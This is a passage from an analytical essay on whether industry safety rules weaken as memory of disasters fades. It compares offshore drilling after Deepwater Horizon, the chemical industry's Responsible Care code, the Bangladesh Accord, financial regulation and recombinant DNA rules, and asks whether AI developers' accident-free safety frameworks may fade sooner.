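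The oil industry had practical reasons not to copy INPO. In 2010, 26 utilities had nuclear plants at 66 fixed sites. The Gulf has more than 50 operators with active production and hundreds of contractors, and they work in changing locations with technology they want to keep from competitors. Companies also fear that shared safety information could be used against them in lawsuits. These obstacles may not be decisive, because nuclear utilities had also kept to themselves before Three Mile Island.

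The Center has gained members since it cut its annual fee from a significant sum to a nominal one. Many of the new members are small independent companies, which now take part in its committees and meetings. The lower fee may also leave the Center with less money of its own and make it more dependent on API.

### How well did the effort last?

Soon after the industry's safety effort began, some experts expected it to fade. Claims Journal (2011) reports that in December 2011 a panel of engineers and scientists said the improvements had to be permanent to guard against complacency. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011) reports that the panel questioned how serious and sustained the effort would be. Over the previous 20 years, companies had shrunk and outsourced their research and concentrated it on finding and producing oil. Erik Milito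 of API replied that the industry was adopting the best parts of successful safety programmes, including independent audits.

Support for safety research faltered and then recovered. BSEE founded the Ocean Energy Safety Institute to study new technology with the industry, but the institute began with too little money and lost the industry's support. It has since restarted under different management with much better funding. Fading memory alone would not predict this recovery.

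In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board warned that companies could treat the new safety systems as a list of tasks to complete. It wanted the rules to set the goal of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. The trade association for drilling contractors had raised a similar objection while the government was drafting its second rule, so this weakness was in the design and did not develop over time.

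The National Academies report that by the tenth anniversary, a third round of audits had found operators making better use of their safety systems, although their commitment remained uneven. Operators of old platforms in shallow water had twice as many deficiencies as operators in deep water. In 2021, a National Academies committee found that government inspectors still focused too much on equipment and too little on how companies managed safety. In 2023, another committee saw little evidence, apart from the Center, that companies were working together to improve their safety culture.

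These reviews mostly describe unfinished work. They do not show companies doing something well in 2012 and badly in 2022, and the audits suggest improvement. But a company can keep its documents in order after its senior managers lose interest, and audits could miss that.

Reform of near-miss reporting is also unfinished. A few weeks before the explosion, 46% of the Deepwater Horizon crew members surveyed said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The government has since created SafeOCS, which pools reports of incidents and near misses. By July 2022, companies accounting for 92% of offshore production were contributing data voluntarily, a much larger share than belonged to the Center. But workers rarely send reports directly. The aviation system that inspired SafeOCS receives about 100,000 reports a year, and it gives people who report their own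 mistakes a legal protection that offshore workers lack.

### Is drilling safer than it was in 2010?

On the tenth anniversary, API declared that offshore work was safer than ever. It has written or updated more than 250 safety standards since the spill. In 2017 the drilling contractors' association introduced more advanced well-control training, which teaches crews to detect trouble and respond as a team. The National Academies call the degree of collaboration among companies after Macondo unprecedented and conclude that the reforms should be reducing overall risk.

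The industry also has a good record of producing oil from deep water. From 1995 to 2013 the government approved 1,271 operating plans for 410 deepwater projects. These projects produced six billion barrels of oil with one death, from a crane accident, and no significant spills. The figures exclude Macondo because it was an exploratory well and the plans covered production.

Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of another blowout. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) recounts that senior managers were giving the Deepwater Horizon crew an award for its excellent injury record when the well blew out. The injury figures may also be unreliable. The Commission found that the United States had the highest reported rate of offshore deaths among comparable countries but the lowest reported rate of injuries, which suggests that companies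 did not report many injuries.

The industry is also much smaller than it was before 2010, and any comparison with those years has to allow for that. From 2001 until the disaster, about 35,000 people worked in the Gulf on 90 large drilling rigs and 3,500 production platforms. There were 60 deaths, 1,550 injuries, and 948 fires and explosions. That is about one death a year for every 5,000 workers, and one fire or explosion a year for every 34 rigs and platforms.

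By 2022 fewer than 1,700 platforms remained. At the old rate, they would have about 50 fires and explosions a year, compared with about 105 before. If they had 60, the total would have fallen by more than 40% even though the average platform had become more dangerous. The mix of work has also changed. Companies removed mainly old platforms in shallow water with low-pressure wells, which reduces minor accidents but hardly affects the chance of another Macondo.

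The National Academies found that the government's incident figures were low and generally improving, but not enough to show whether the risk of a disaster had risen or fallen over the decade. The absence of another huge blowout adds little evidence either way. The Gulf went 31 years between the Ixtoc and Macondo blowouts. If such events happen once in 31 years on average, the chance of having none between April 2010 and December 2026 is about 59%. Even if the risk had doubled, that chance would be 34%.

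### The well-control rule

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of a well, meant to seal the well in an emergency. The one at Macondo failed. In April 2016 BSEE issued a well-control rule that set stricter requirements for these devices and for well design. It also required a minimum safety margin during drilling, real-time remote monitoring of some wells, and reports of preventer failures.

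The rule took six years to write. Most of it had been in force for only nine months when President Trump ordered officials to reconsider it in April 2017, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* recounts. That was too short a time to learn how the rule affected rare accidents. *When All Hell Breaks Loose*, a critical timeline by the government watchdog group POGO, reports that drilling fluid later leaked from a blowout preventer on the drillship Noble Don Taylor. Investigators found a broken seal and internal damage. BSEE then proposed a looser rule in 2018.

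The final revision, in May 2019, left most of the 2016 rule unchanged but made it easier for operators to seek exemptions from the fixed safety margin and from remote monitoring where these did not suit a particular well. BSEE had reportedly already granted 1,700 waivers. A waiver can make engineering sense, but such a large number suggests either that the rule suited many wells badly or that officials were enforcing it loosely.

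The Interior Department's view of the revision changed with the government. In the department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019), officials said the revision removed unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. Environmental groups sued, arguing that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule. Four years later the department said the revision had weakened some safety provisions, and it reversed some of the changes.

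However, the Biden administration also concluded that many provisions of the 2019 rule helped to keep drilling safe, and it left them in place despite having strong political reasons to reject its predecessor's work. This is the best evidence that the 2019 revision was partly a correction of requirements that did not work well.

In February 2025, two months before the fifteenth anniversary of the disaster, President Trump's new interior secretary ordered a review of the 2023 version of the rule. The resulting proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), is narrow. Operators would have 120 days to start investigating a preventer failure instead of the current 90, as under the 2019 rule. They would send some failure reports only to the organisation that collects the data for BSEE. They would also keep proof of their outside inspectors' qualifications on file and show it to BSEE only on request.

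BSEE says that without the longer deadline, operators might have to bring a preventer to the surface too early. The change in paperwork is harder to judge. Officials could still check an inspector's qualifications, but only if they thought to ask. The whole proposal would save the industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year, so cost savings alone hardly explain rewriting the rule.

Regulators have updated some requirements in the meantime. NIST (2026), the government's standards institute, records a June 2026 rule that adopted the 2018 edition of API's standard for well-control equipment. Regulators took eight years to adopt the industry's own standard, for reasons unrelated to forgetting the spill.

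The government loosened the rule in 2019, tightened it in 2023, and proposed to loosen it again in 2026. Each move followed the arrival of a new president from the other party, so politics explains the timing best. If fading memory had driven the changes, the rule should have grown steadily weaker. Fading memory may have made the 2019 relaxation easier, but that cannot be tested on this record, because the relaxation also followed the first change of president since the disaster, in 2017.

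### Putting the regulator back together

In July 2026 the government partly reversed the reorganisation it had made after the spill. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged BSEE with the leasing bureau but left the office that collects revenue separate. According to the order, the two bureaus had duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff, and the safety reforms made since 2010 remain in force. The main rules do remain, but in 2018 the government dropped one requirement for outside verification of equipment.

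Officials still remember the disaster, but their order leaves out much of the case for the arrangement they are ending. It says that reviews found the root causes mainly in companies' operations, not in the organisation of the old regulator. The Commission blamed the companies for the blowout, but also found that conflicting duties had made the regulator more vulnerable to outside pressure, and it recommended an independent safety agency.

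That case was never conclusive. The National Academies say that nobody has presented compelling evidence that BSEE or its predecessor acted improperly in overseeing the industry. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), the energy lawyer Jim Noe says people had discussed reuniting the bureaus ever since the split, and that the aim was efficiency, not a response to pressure from oil companies. The industry's early reaction to the merger was largely positive, according to Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals Administration*.

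*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated offshore regulation after the spill have warned that the merger could harm safety. The effect may depend more on staffing than on how the agencies are organised. After 2012, Congress gave BSEE enough money to nearly double the number of its inspectors in the Gulf. The administration now proposes to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman).

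Officials carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, when the government oversaw nearly 1,300 offshore structures of all kinds. That is about nine inspections per structure, so some cuts might do little harm if inspectors concentrated on the most dangerous sites. The order requires the new agency to expand and modernise its inspection programme and to report on its progress by July 2027.

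### The North Sea after Piper Alpha

In 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea killed 165 crew members and two rescuers. Britain then adopted the safety case, a detailed document in which a company must show how it will control the hazards of a particular installation. Before work can begin, a team of at least 12 specialists may spend several months examining it. British inspections last several days and cover management as well as equipment, whereas American inspections usually take a day or less.

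From 2004 to 2009, 16 to 21 years after Piper Alpha, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both, so the Commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation. The comparison is encouraging for the safety case, but it does not show that European vigilance had not declined. Europe could have become less safe over time and still been safer than the United States. Also, most offshore deaths do not come from the kind of disaster that the safety case is mainly meant to prevent.

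Some North Sea operators had let their standards slip. In 2003 a gas leak killed two men on Shell's Brent Bravo platform, and a former manager who had led a safety review said that the company had ignored his warnings from 1999. Shell denied that it had operated at high levels of risk. That November, a gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha and flooded the platform with methane, which did not ignite because the day was windy and there was no spark. BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode. An engineer who was on board said that BP was preparing to sell the field and was running it at minimum cost.

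## Which arrangements slow the fading?

A company will keep to safety rules for longer if dropping them brings a penalty that does not depend on anyone remembering the last disaster. Suppose the rules cost $10 million a year, and managers believe they lower the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster by one percentage point. The rules then seem worth $20 million a year. If the managers' estimate of that reduction halves every five years, then after five years the rules will seem worth only what they cost. But if dropping them would also add $8 million a year to the company's insurance premiums, the company would keep them for nearly 17 years. If the extra premium were more than $10 million, it would never drop them, whatever its managers believed.

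Several features of an arrangement can create such a cost. An outside enforcer can punish a company that slips, and a binding contract lets another party take it to arbitration or court. Leaving may be expensive, or each company may have to pay for accidents at the others. Regular reminders, such as inspections, instead keep up the belief in the danger. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly says that effective programmes draw on pressure from government or campaign groups, check compliance impartially, and have a forum for revising their rules.

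Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, began with few of these features and added outside checks 15 years later, so it offers a rare chance to compare the same arrangement before and after the change.

### Responsible Care in its early years

After Bhopal, chemical companies had good reason to worry about one another's accidents. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, and tracked the share prices of 735 companies for five days after each. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after that.

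Barnett and King found that accidents at member companies hurt the rest of the industry less once the code existed, and that non-members benefited as much as members. To test whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal, they added the time since the disaster to their analysis and found that it had no significant effect. They attribute the change to better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials, while the trade association spent millions on advertising.

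However, members' plants did not become cleaner any faster than non-members' from 1990 to 1996. King and Lenox estimated how much toxic pollution each plant should emit based on its size and products, with more weight on more toxic chemicals, and then tracked how far its actual emissions differed from that estimate. Companies tended to be dirtier than their competitors when they joined, and in some versions of the analysis they then improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the ten years of data, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the programme.

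The comparison is difficult because companies chose whether to join. A company that expected to struggle with pollution might have joined to get help or to deflect criticism. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using factors that affect whether a company joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, but it would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

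The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

These results suggest that a code can weaken companies' motive for enforcing it. Companies had joined forces because each could suffer for the others' accidents. Responsible Care reduced the risk that one company's accident would hurt the others' share prices, but it did not make their plants cleaner, and companies then had less reason to hold one another to the code. This was a design flaw rather than a result of fading memory. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified the collective action problem when the programme was five years old.

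### Did the effect on accidents fade?

The code may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had more of these accidents than non-members (1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12). But after adjusting for the kinds of company that joined, the researchers estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction.

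They attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to money. A company can prevent accidents fairly cheaply if its senior managers pay attention, and preventing them saves on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution often takes new equipment and may bring no profit. Responsible Care directed managers' attention to safety by making chief executives sign annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings.

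But the estimate is fragile. It implies that without the code, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. It is also significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The estimated reduction in accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of the code is 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice the reduction in all accidents, even though the total includes these accidents. Pairing members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gives a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100.

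Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the code's benefits faded. They suggest that the code may have worked only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry may have caught up with members.

Companies outside the trade association may have caught up with its members, which would mean the lesson had spread. In 1992 the federal workplace safety agency issued a standard for preventing chemical accidents that applied to members and non-members alike. By 2002, according to Li and colleagues, the association recognised that the law had caught up with its code. The two studies' results may also differ by chance, because the later study covers only 150 accidents and the earlier result was barely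 statistically significant.

### What outside certification changed

In the code's first years, nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed it. Li and colleagues report that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies the code required them to disclose. Of the 58% that responded, only 17% answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaign group repeated its survey two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information.

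In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. Members had to start obtaining it in 2005, finish by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Barnett and King say that the association changed its leadership partly in response to research showing that the programme had not reduced pollution, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some lax members. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an official named Yosie defended the programme by citing its new management system and a security code with outside verification.

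The industry therefore tightened its rules about 20 years after Bhopal, when fading memory should have loosened them. Critics could press for the change because the government had collected emissions data from every large plant since 1987, so researchers could compare members with non-members. There is no comparable public record of INPO's grades.

The stricter design, third-party certification, has not produced a measurable improvement. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period, although a 2013 draft had reportedly found a reduction. One possible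 reason is that auditors certify how a company manages safety and pollution, not how many accidents it has or how much it pollutes.

The programme has lasted. Nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024). A code can therefore last 35 years, and its written rules can become stricter, without good evidence that it still makes plants safer.

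### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

The clothing industry tried a different design after Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on April 24, 2013, and killed more than 1,100 people. Most of them worked in garment factories that supplied foreign brands. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers had ordered people back to work. The brands' auditors had visited some of the factories but had not checked whether the building was sound.

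Within weeks of the 2013 Rana Plaza collapse, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that eventually covered more than 200 companies and about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from any supplier that refused to carry them out. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on the governing committee. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

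The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands they accused of failing to get suppliers to make repairs on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million in January 2018, nearly five years after the Rana Plaza collapse. In the coal mines that Madsen studied, the effect of a death wore off in about the same time. Unions whose members work in the factories do not need news coverage to remind them of the danger.

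The first round of inspections, completed in 2014, found more than 80,000 hazards at about 1,100 factories. By the end of the first contract in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards that inspectors had identified, though many repairs were late. A new fire door or a stronger column keeps protecting people after the brands lose interest, but somebody still has to make sure the door stays unlocked.

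The contract's main weakness was that it expired. In June 2017 brands and unions agreed on a successor, which took effect when the first contract ended in 2018. But factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted control, and a court case threatened to close the Accord's office in Dhaka. In 2020 the office handed its inspections over to a new council on which factory owners sit alongside brands and unions, so the owners now help run the body that inspects their factories. The brands' promise to the unions has outlasted the original contract. Brands and unions signed another binding agreement in 2021, renewed it in 2023 for three years with automatic renewal for three more, and have extended the programme to Pakistan.

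Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies did not sign the Accord. In July 2013 they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that failed to make repairs. Its members made commitments to one another, but unions were not parties and could not take a brand to arbitration. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018 and reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs. Some of its members then created a smaller successor, Nirapon.

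The Alliance's repair record is evidence that an arrangement can get results without a binding contract. Both the Alliance and the Accord made rapid progress while Rana Plaza was a recent memory. They differed more afterward, since the Accord's unions had a contract to defend and a say in its renewal. But the Alliance was always meant to last five years, so its closure does not prove that its members had lost interest. The Accord's brands were also mostly European and may have faced more pressure from unions and customers at home, whichever agreement they joined.

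Both arrangements also covered only the export clothing industry. In July 2021 a fire at a food factory near Dhaka killed more than 50 people, some of them trapped behind a locked exit.

### The designs compared

The table sets five arrangements against the features that might slow fading.

| | INPO | Responsible Care | Center for Offshore Safety | Bangladesh Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
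| Outside enforcer | The NRC | None at first; outside auditors since 2005 | None for its own guidance | Unions, through arbitration | None |
| Shared financial loss | Mutual insurance | Falls in share prices, which shrank after 1989 | None built in | None built in | None built in |
| Binding contract | Insurance policies that require membership | Membership rules only | None | Between brands and unions | Among companies only |
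| Cost of leaving | Very high | Loss of trade association membership | Low | High during a contract, low at renewal | Low |
| Regular reminders | Plant evaluations and grades | Yearly self-assessments; audits every three years since 2005 | Pooled safety data | Repeated inspections with public results | Repeated inspections until 2018 |
| Later history | Still active after 47 years, with mixed evidence on strength | Stricter rules, no measured gain from certification | Never gained strong powers | Renewed three times, with local inspections handed over | Closed in 2018 |

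INPO has all five features and the strongest record. An outside enforcer matters partly because, as King and Lenox point out, antitrust law, which forbids competitors to act together against a rival, often limits the penalties a trade association can impose. They propose that "informed outsiders" administer sanctions. Responsible Care's auditors are outsiders, but certification alone gives them much less power than the NRC has over a nuclear plant.

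An association doesn't slowly lose members if leaving would seriously harm them, but this condition is hard to create. Barnett and King observe that weak enforcement may be necessary to attract companies. INPO avoided this problem because the utilities' insurer requires membership. Large chemical companies could refuse to buy from suppliers that ignore the code, since chemical makers are one another's best customers, but there is only anecdotal evidence that they do.

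Insurance can also keep companies careful after their managers have stopped worrying, because they still have to pay a premium every year. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways insurers reduce harm, such as inspecting their customers, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover the worst. But insurance also makes accidents less costly to the company that causes them, and some insurers have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout concludes that insurance works best against catastrophic accidents, and recommends that a few leading AI developers share a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the idea.

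An insurer can become complacent too. If it sets premiums by recent claims, a long quiet period will make cover cheaper and remove much of the pressure on firms to stay safe, just as memory fades. The utilities' insurer partly avoids this by using INPO's grades to set premiums, since grades can fall without an accident.

### Is government regulation the remedy?

Replacing voluntary rules with law may not stop the fading. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that financial law fades too. He described a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight tightens after a crash and then loosens as markets recover and the public loses interest.

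Coffee's explanation depends on organisation as well as memory. Investors are numerous and most have too little at stake to lobby, but a crash makes them angry enough for politicians to act on their behalf. Banks are few and have a great deal at stake, so they keep lobbying after everyone else has lost interest. They can seek exemptions, press for smaller agency budgets and try to soften the detailed rules that put a law into effect. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required 235 sets of such rules, according to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012).

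Coffee concluded that reformers should pass strong laws while a crisis gives them the chance. But Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that legislators know too little in a crisis to write good laws, so laws passed then should expire unless Congress renews them. Her proposal would force legislators to reconsider bad rules, but it would also put good ones up for renewal at about the time the public had stopped paying attention.

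Later events fit Coffee's curve fairly well. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for automatically applying Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision to a bank from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that weaker rules and less assertive supervision had contributed.

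Laws weaken at different speeds, however. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank after eight years, but the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking kept its central provisions for 66 years, until 1999, when almost everyone who had helped write it would have left politics. A law remains in force until a majority votes to change it, whereas a voluntary code can lapse when its members stop trying. This advantage helps explain why the main offshore reforms have outlived several changes of government.

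But officials can stop enforcing a law that is still on the books. Taylor and Wolak write that before the 2008 crisis, regulators failed in several important cases to enforce existing rules. When Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the power to object but did not. Taylor and Wolak partly blame regulatory capture, in which an agency and the companies it oversees come to serve each other's interests. Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives and paid for publications that defended its privileges.

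Some of the apparent difference between law and self-regulation may arise because outsiders can see changes in law more easily. Governments publish their rules and debate changes to them, so a repeal leaves a record. INPO's grades are secret, so lenient grading would leave no public record. Historians will therefore find more examples of law weakening even if private rules weaken just as often. Enforcement is hard to observe in both cases, unless the law requires something anyone can count, such as the four inspections a year at underground coal mines, where a missed visit is a plain breach.

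Banks also have less reason than nuclear operators to fear that a rival's recklessness will harm the whole industry. Taylor and Wolak point out that utilities can make electricity in other ways, whereas governments consider banking essential and have rescued large banks in a crisis. A body like INPO might therefore do little for banks, even if it were well designed.

The evidence supports combining law with self-regulation. The chemical industry's code worked best at preventing accidents, which the law already made expensive. Law and self-regulation, like the NRC and INPO, protect people best when neither relies too heavily on the other.

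### Few cases, and mostly survivors

Nobody can work out from these cases how much each feature contributes. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table contains only five arrangements. The features also tend to occur together. INPO has all of them, so its record cannot show whether the insurance, the NRC or the grades mattered most. Researchers have rarely collected the evidence that would help. Barnett and King cite a 2000 review that found only one management study examining conditions both before and after an industry began to regulate itself, and that study was about hotels protecting the view at Niagara Falls.

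Researchers also tend to study bodies that lasted long enough to become well known. Suppose ten industries set up inspection bodies with a strong outside enforcer, and seven collapsed within three years because companies resented the pressure. Those seven would have left few records, so a researcher looking 20 years later would find the three survivors and might conclude that strong enforcers make self-regulation last. Of the five arrangements in the table, only the Alliance has closed, and it did so on schedule.

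## Should rules made without an accident fade faster?

AI developers wrote their safety frameworks without an accident to prompt them, and there are reasons to expect such rules to weaken sooner than INPO's. The closest historical test is genetic engineering in the 1970s, when scientists agreed to restrict their own research before anyone was harmed. Their voluntary agreement began to weaken after little more than a year. The government rules that replaced it are still in force 50 years later, although officials have loosened them greatly, mainly because experts concluded the danger was smaller than they had feared.

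### The argument for faster fading

The argument runs as follows:

1. An industry that has had no disaster has no shared loss to remember.
2. Its companies have not created a common safety body in an emergency, when they would have been readier to give up some independence.
3. They have never lost money or customers because of a rival's failure.
4. Each product release that passes without a disaster makes caution look less necessary.
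5. Therefore, the industry's rules will weaken faster than rules that followed a disaster.

The mining studies give some support to the premise about memory. A minor accident made a mine safer for about a year, and a death made it safer for about five years, so a smaller shock seems to have a shorter effect. But none of those studies tracked a precaution adopted without an accident.

Nuclear history supports the premise about a common body. In 1975 Congress required every nuclear operator to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant. Trout points out that the operators still did not create an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. The accident came only four years after the law, so they might eventually have created one without it.

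The Center for Offshore Safety shows that an emergency does not guarantee a strong self-regulatory body. Companies can also join an existing body without a disaster of their own. TerraPower, which is developing a new type of reactor, has joined INPO, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. AI developers have no equivalent to join. Trout sees the possible beginnings of one in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, but thinks it has a very long way to go.

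The premise about rivals has the best support. A chemical company's accident hurt its competitors' share prices much more after Bhopal than before, so investors seem to have learned that one company's failure could hurt the rest. That knowledge does not always improve safety. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose failings at both companies. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed them to settle out of court to avoid more bad publicity.

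Uneventful releases would lower even a careful developer's estimate of the danger, as quiet years do for a reactor operator. Suppose developers follow the same updating rule, expect one serious accident in 50 releases (a = 1, b = 50), and will drop a precaution when their estimate falls to one in 100. With no accident, they will drop it after 50 releases. If an accident had happened at the outset, a would be 2 and the estimate would start at one in 25, so they would keep the precaution for 150 quiet releases. In both cases, the first 50 quiet releases halve the estimate. On this account, fear fades at the same rate with or without an initial accident, but rules made without one weaken sooner because there was less fear to begin with.

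The calculation assumes that every release carries the same risk. New AI models can do things that older ones could not, so the older models' clean record can reassure people even though it is a poor guide to the new models' safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake by Boeing with the 737 MAX 8. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for more than a year.

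### The argument against

A rule made without an accident and based on a written analysis doesn't lose its justification as witnesses retire, because it never had any. But the people who wrote it can also leave, and their successors may not understand the analysis or believe it.

A forecast can also become more convincing with time. The memory of a disaster is usually strongest at first, whereas a warning about a future technology may sound far-fetched until the technology begins to behave as predicted. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that three US states had passed laws on AI safety frameworks, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a proposal for federal legislation. Political support for rules can evidently grow without an accident to prompt it, but this doesn't mean that developers keep their own promises better.

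People often fail to act on warnings. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind Bhopal, Challenger and Three Mile Island beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. An industry that relies on forecasts needs its managers to act on such warnings.

Rules written in calm may be better designed, because there is time to consult and test. Romano complains of the opposite in financial laws passed in a crisis. But a well-designed rule may still go unenforced. Kroll and colleagues cite the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that organisations often need a disaster before they adopt a precaution and insist on it.

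### Genetic engineering before any accident

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining DNA from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to an experiment Berg was planning with a monkey virus. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Pollack worried about combining its genes with those of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

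In a July 1974 letter, a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily stop certain experiments until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to keep the new recombinant DNA molecules from spreading. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* quotes the letter.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. James Watson, who had helped launch the moratorium, called for ending it without adopting the strict categories of experiment that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, a biologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, asked what had changed in six months (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

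Scientists had learned a little about the hazard. Two British researchers presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. The safeguards had changed more. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, promoted the use of organisms too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and one group designed a safer virus for carrying genes. Those at the meeting voted to resume work with safeguards matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. This broadly met the moratorium's own conditions, so the moratorium did not simply fade, although the safer virus had not yet been made.

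Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreement was losing its hold by the spring of 1976. By his account, scientists were drifting from what they had agreed at Asilomar about 15 months earlier. This is the clearest sign of fading in the case, although he gives no count of breaches and was explaining why he had issued new rules before finishing an environmental review. He does not attribute the drift to any new evidence of safety.

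On June 23, 1976, NIH issued guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through glove ports. Institutions with NIH funding had to comply, so two years after the moratorium began, the rules had an enforcer even though there had been no accident.

Public concern was rising too. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to the more hazardous work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in early 1977 the city let the research proceed with a few extra restrictions. Members of Congress introduced at least 12 bills to regulate the research, but they lost enthusiasm during 1977 and 1978, and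 none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

### The relaxations

The guidelines were meant to start with high containment and lower it only after evidence supported a change in the estimated risk. The table lists the main changes and what preceded each one, drawn from Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, and Talbot.

| Date | What NIH changed | What came before |
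|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered containment for most experiments and exempted some | Expert workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977; meetings on viruses and plant diseases |
| January 1980 | Lowered containment for some K-12 experiments | Plan for risk experiments, September 1979 |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment for more kinds of host cell | Workshop on risk, April 1980 |
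| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts | Letter from representatives of local safety committees |
| April 1982 | Revised the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding | Proposal to make them voluntary |

The Falmouth workshop is the best evidence for learning. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. About 80% of studies used K-12, so this finding alone justified relaxing the rules substantially. NIH then took four years to exempt the strain. If officials had simply lost interest in the danger, one would expect them to have acted faster.

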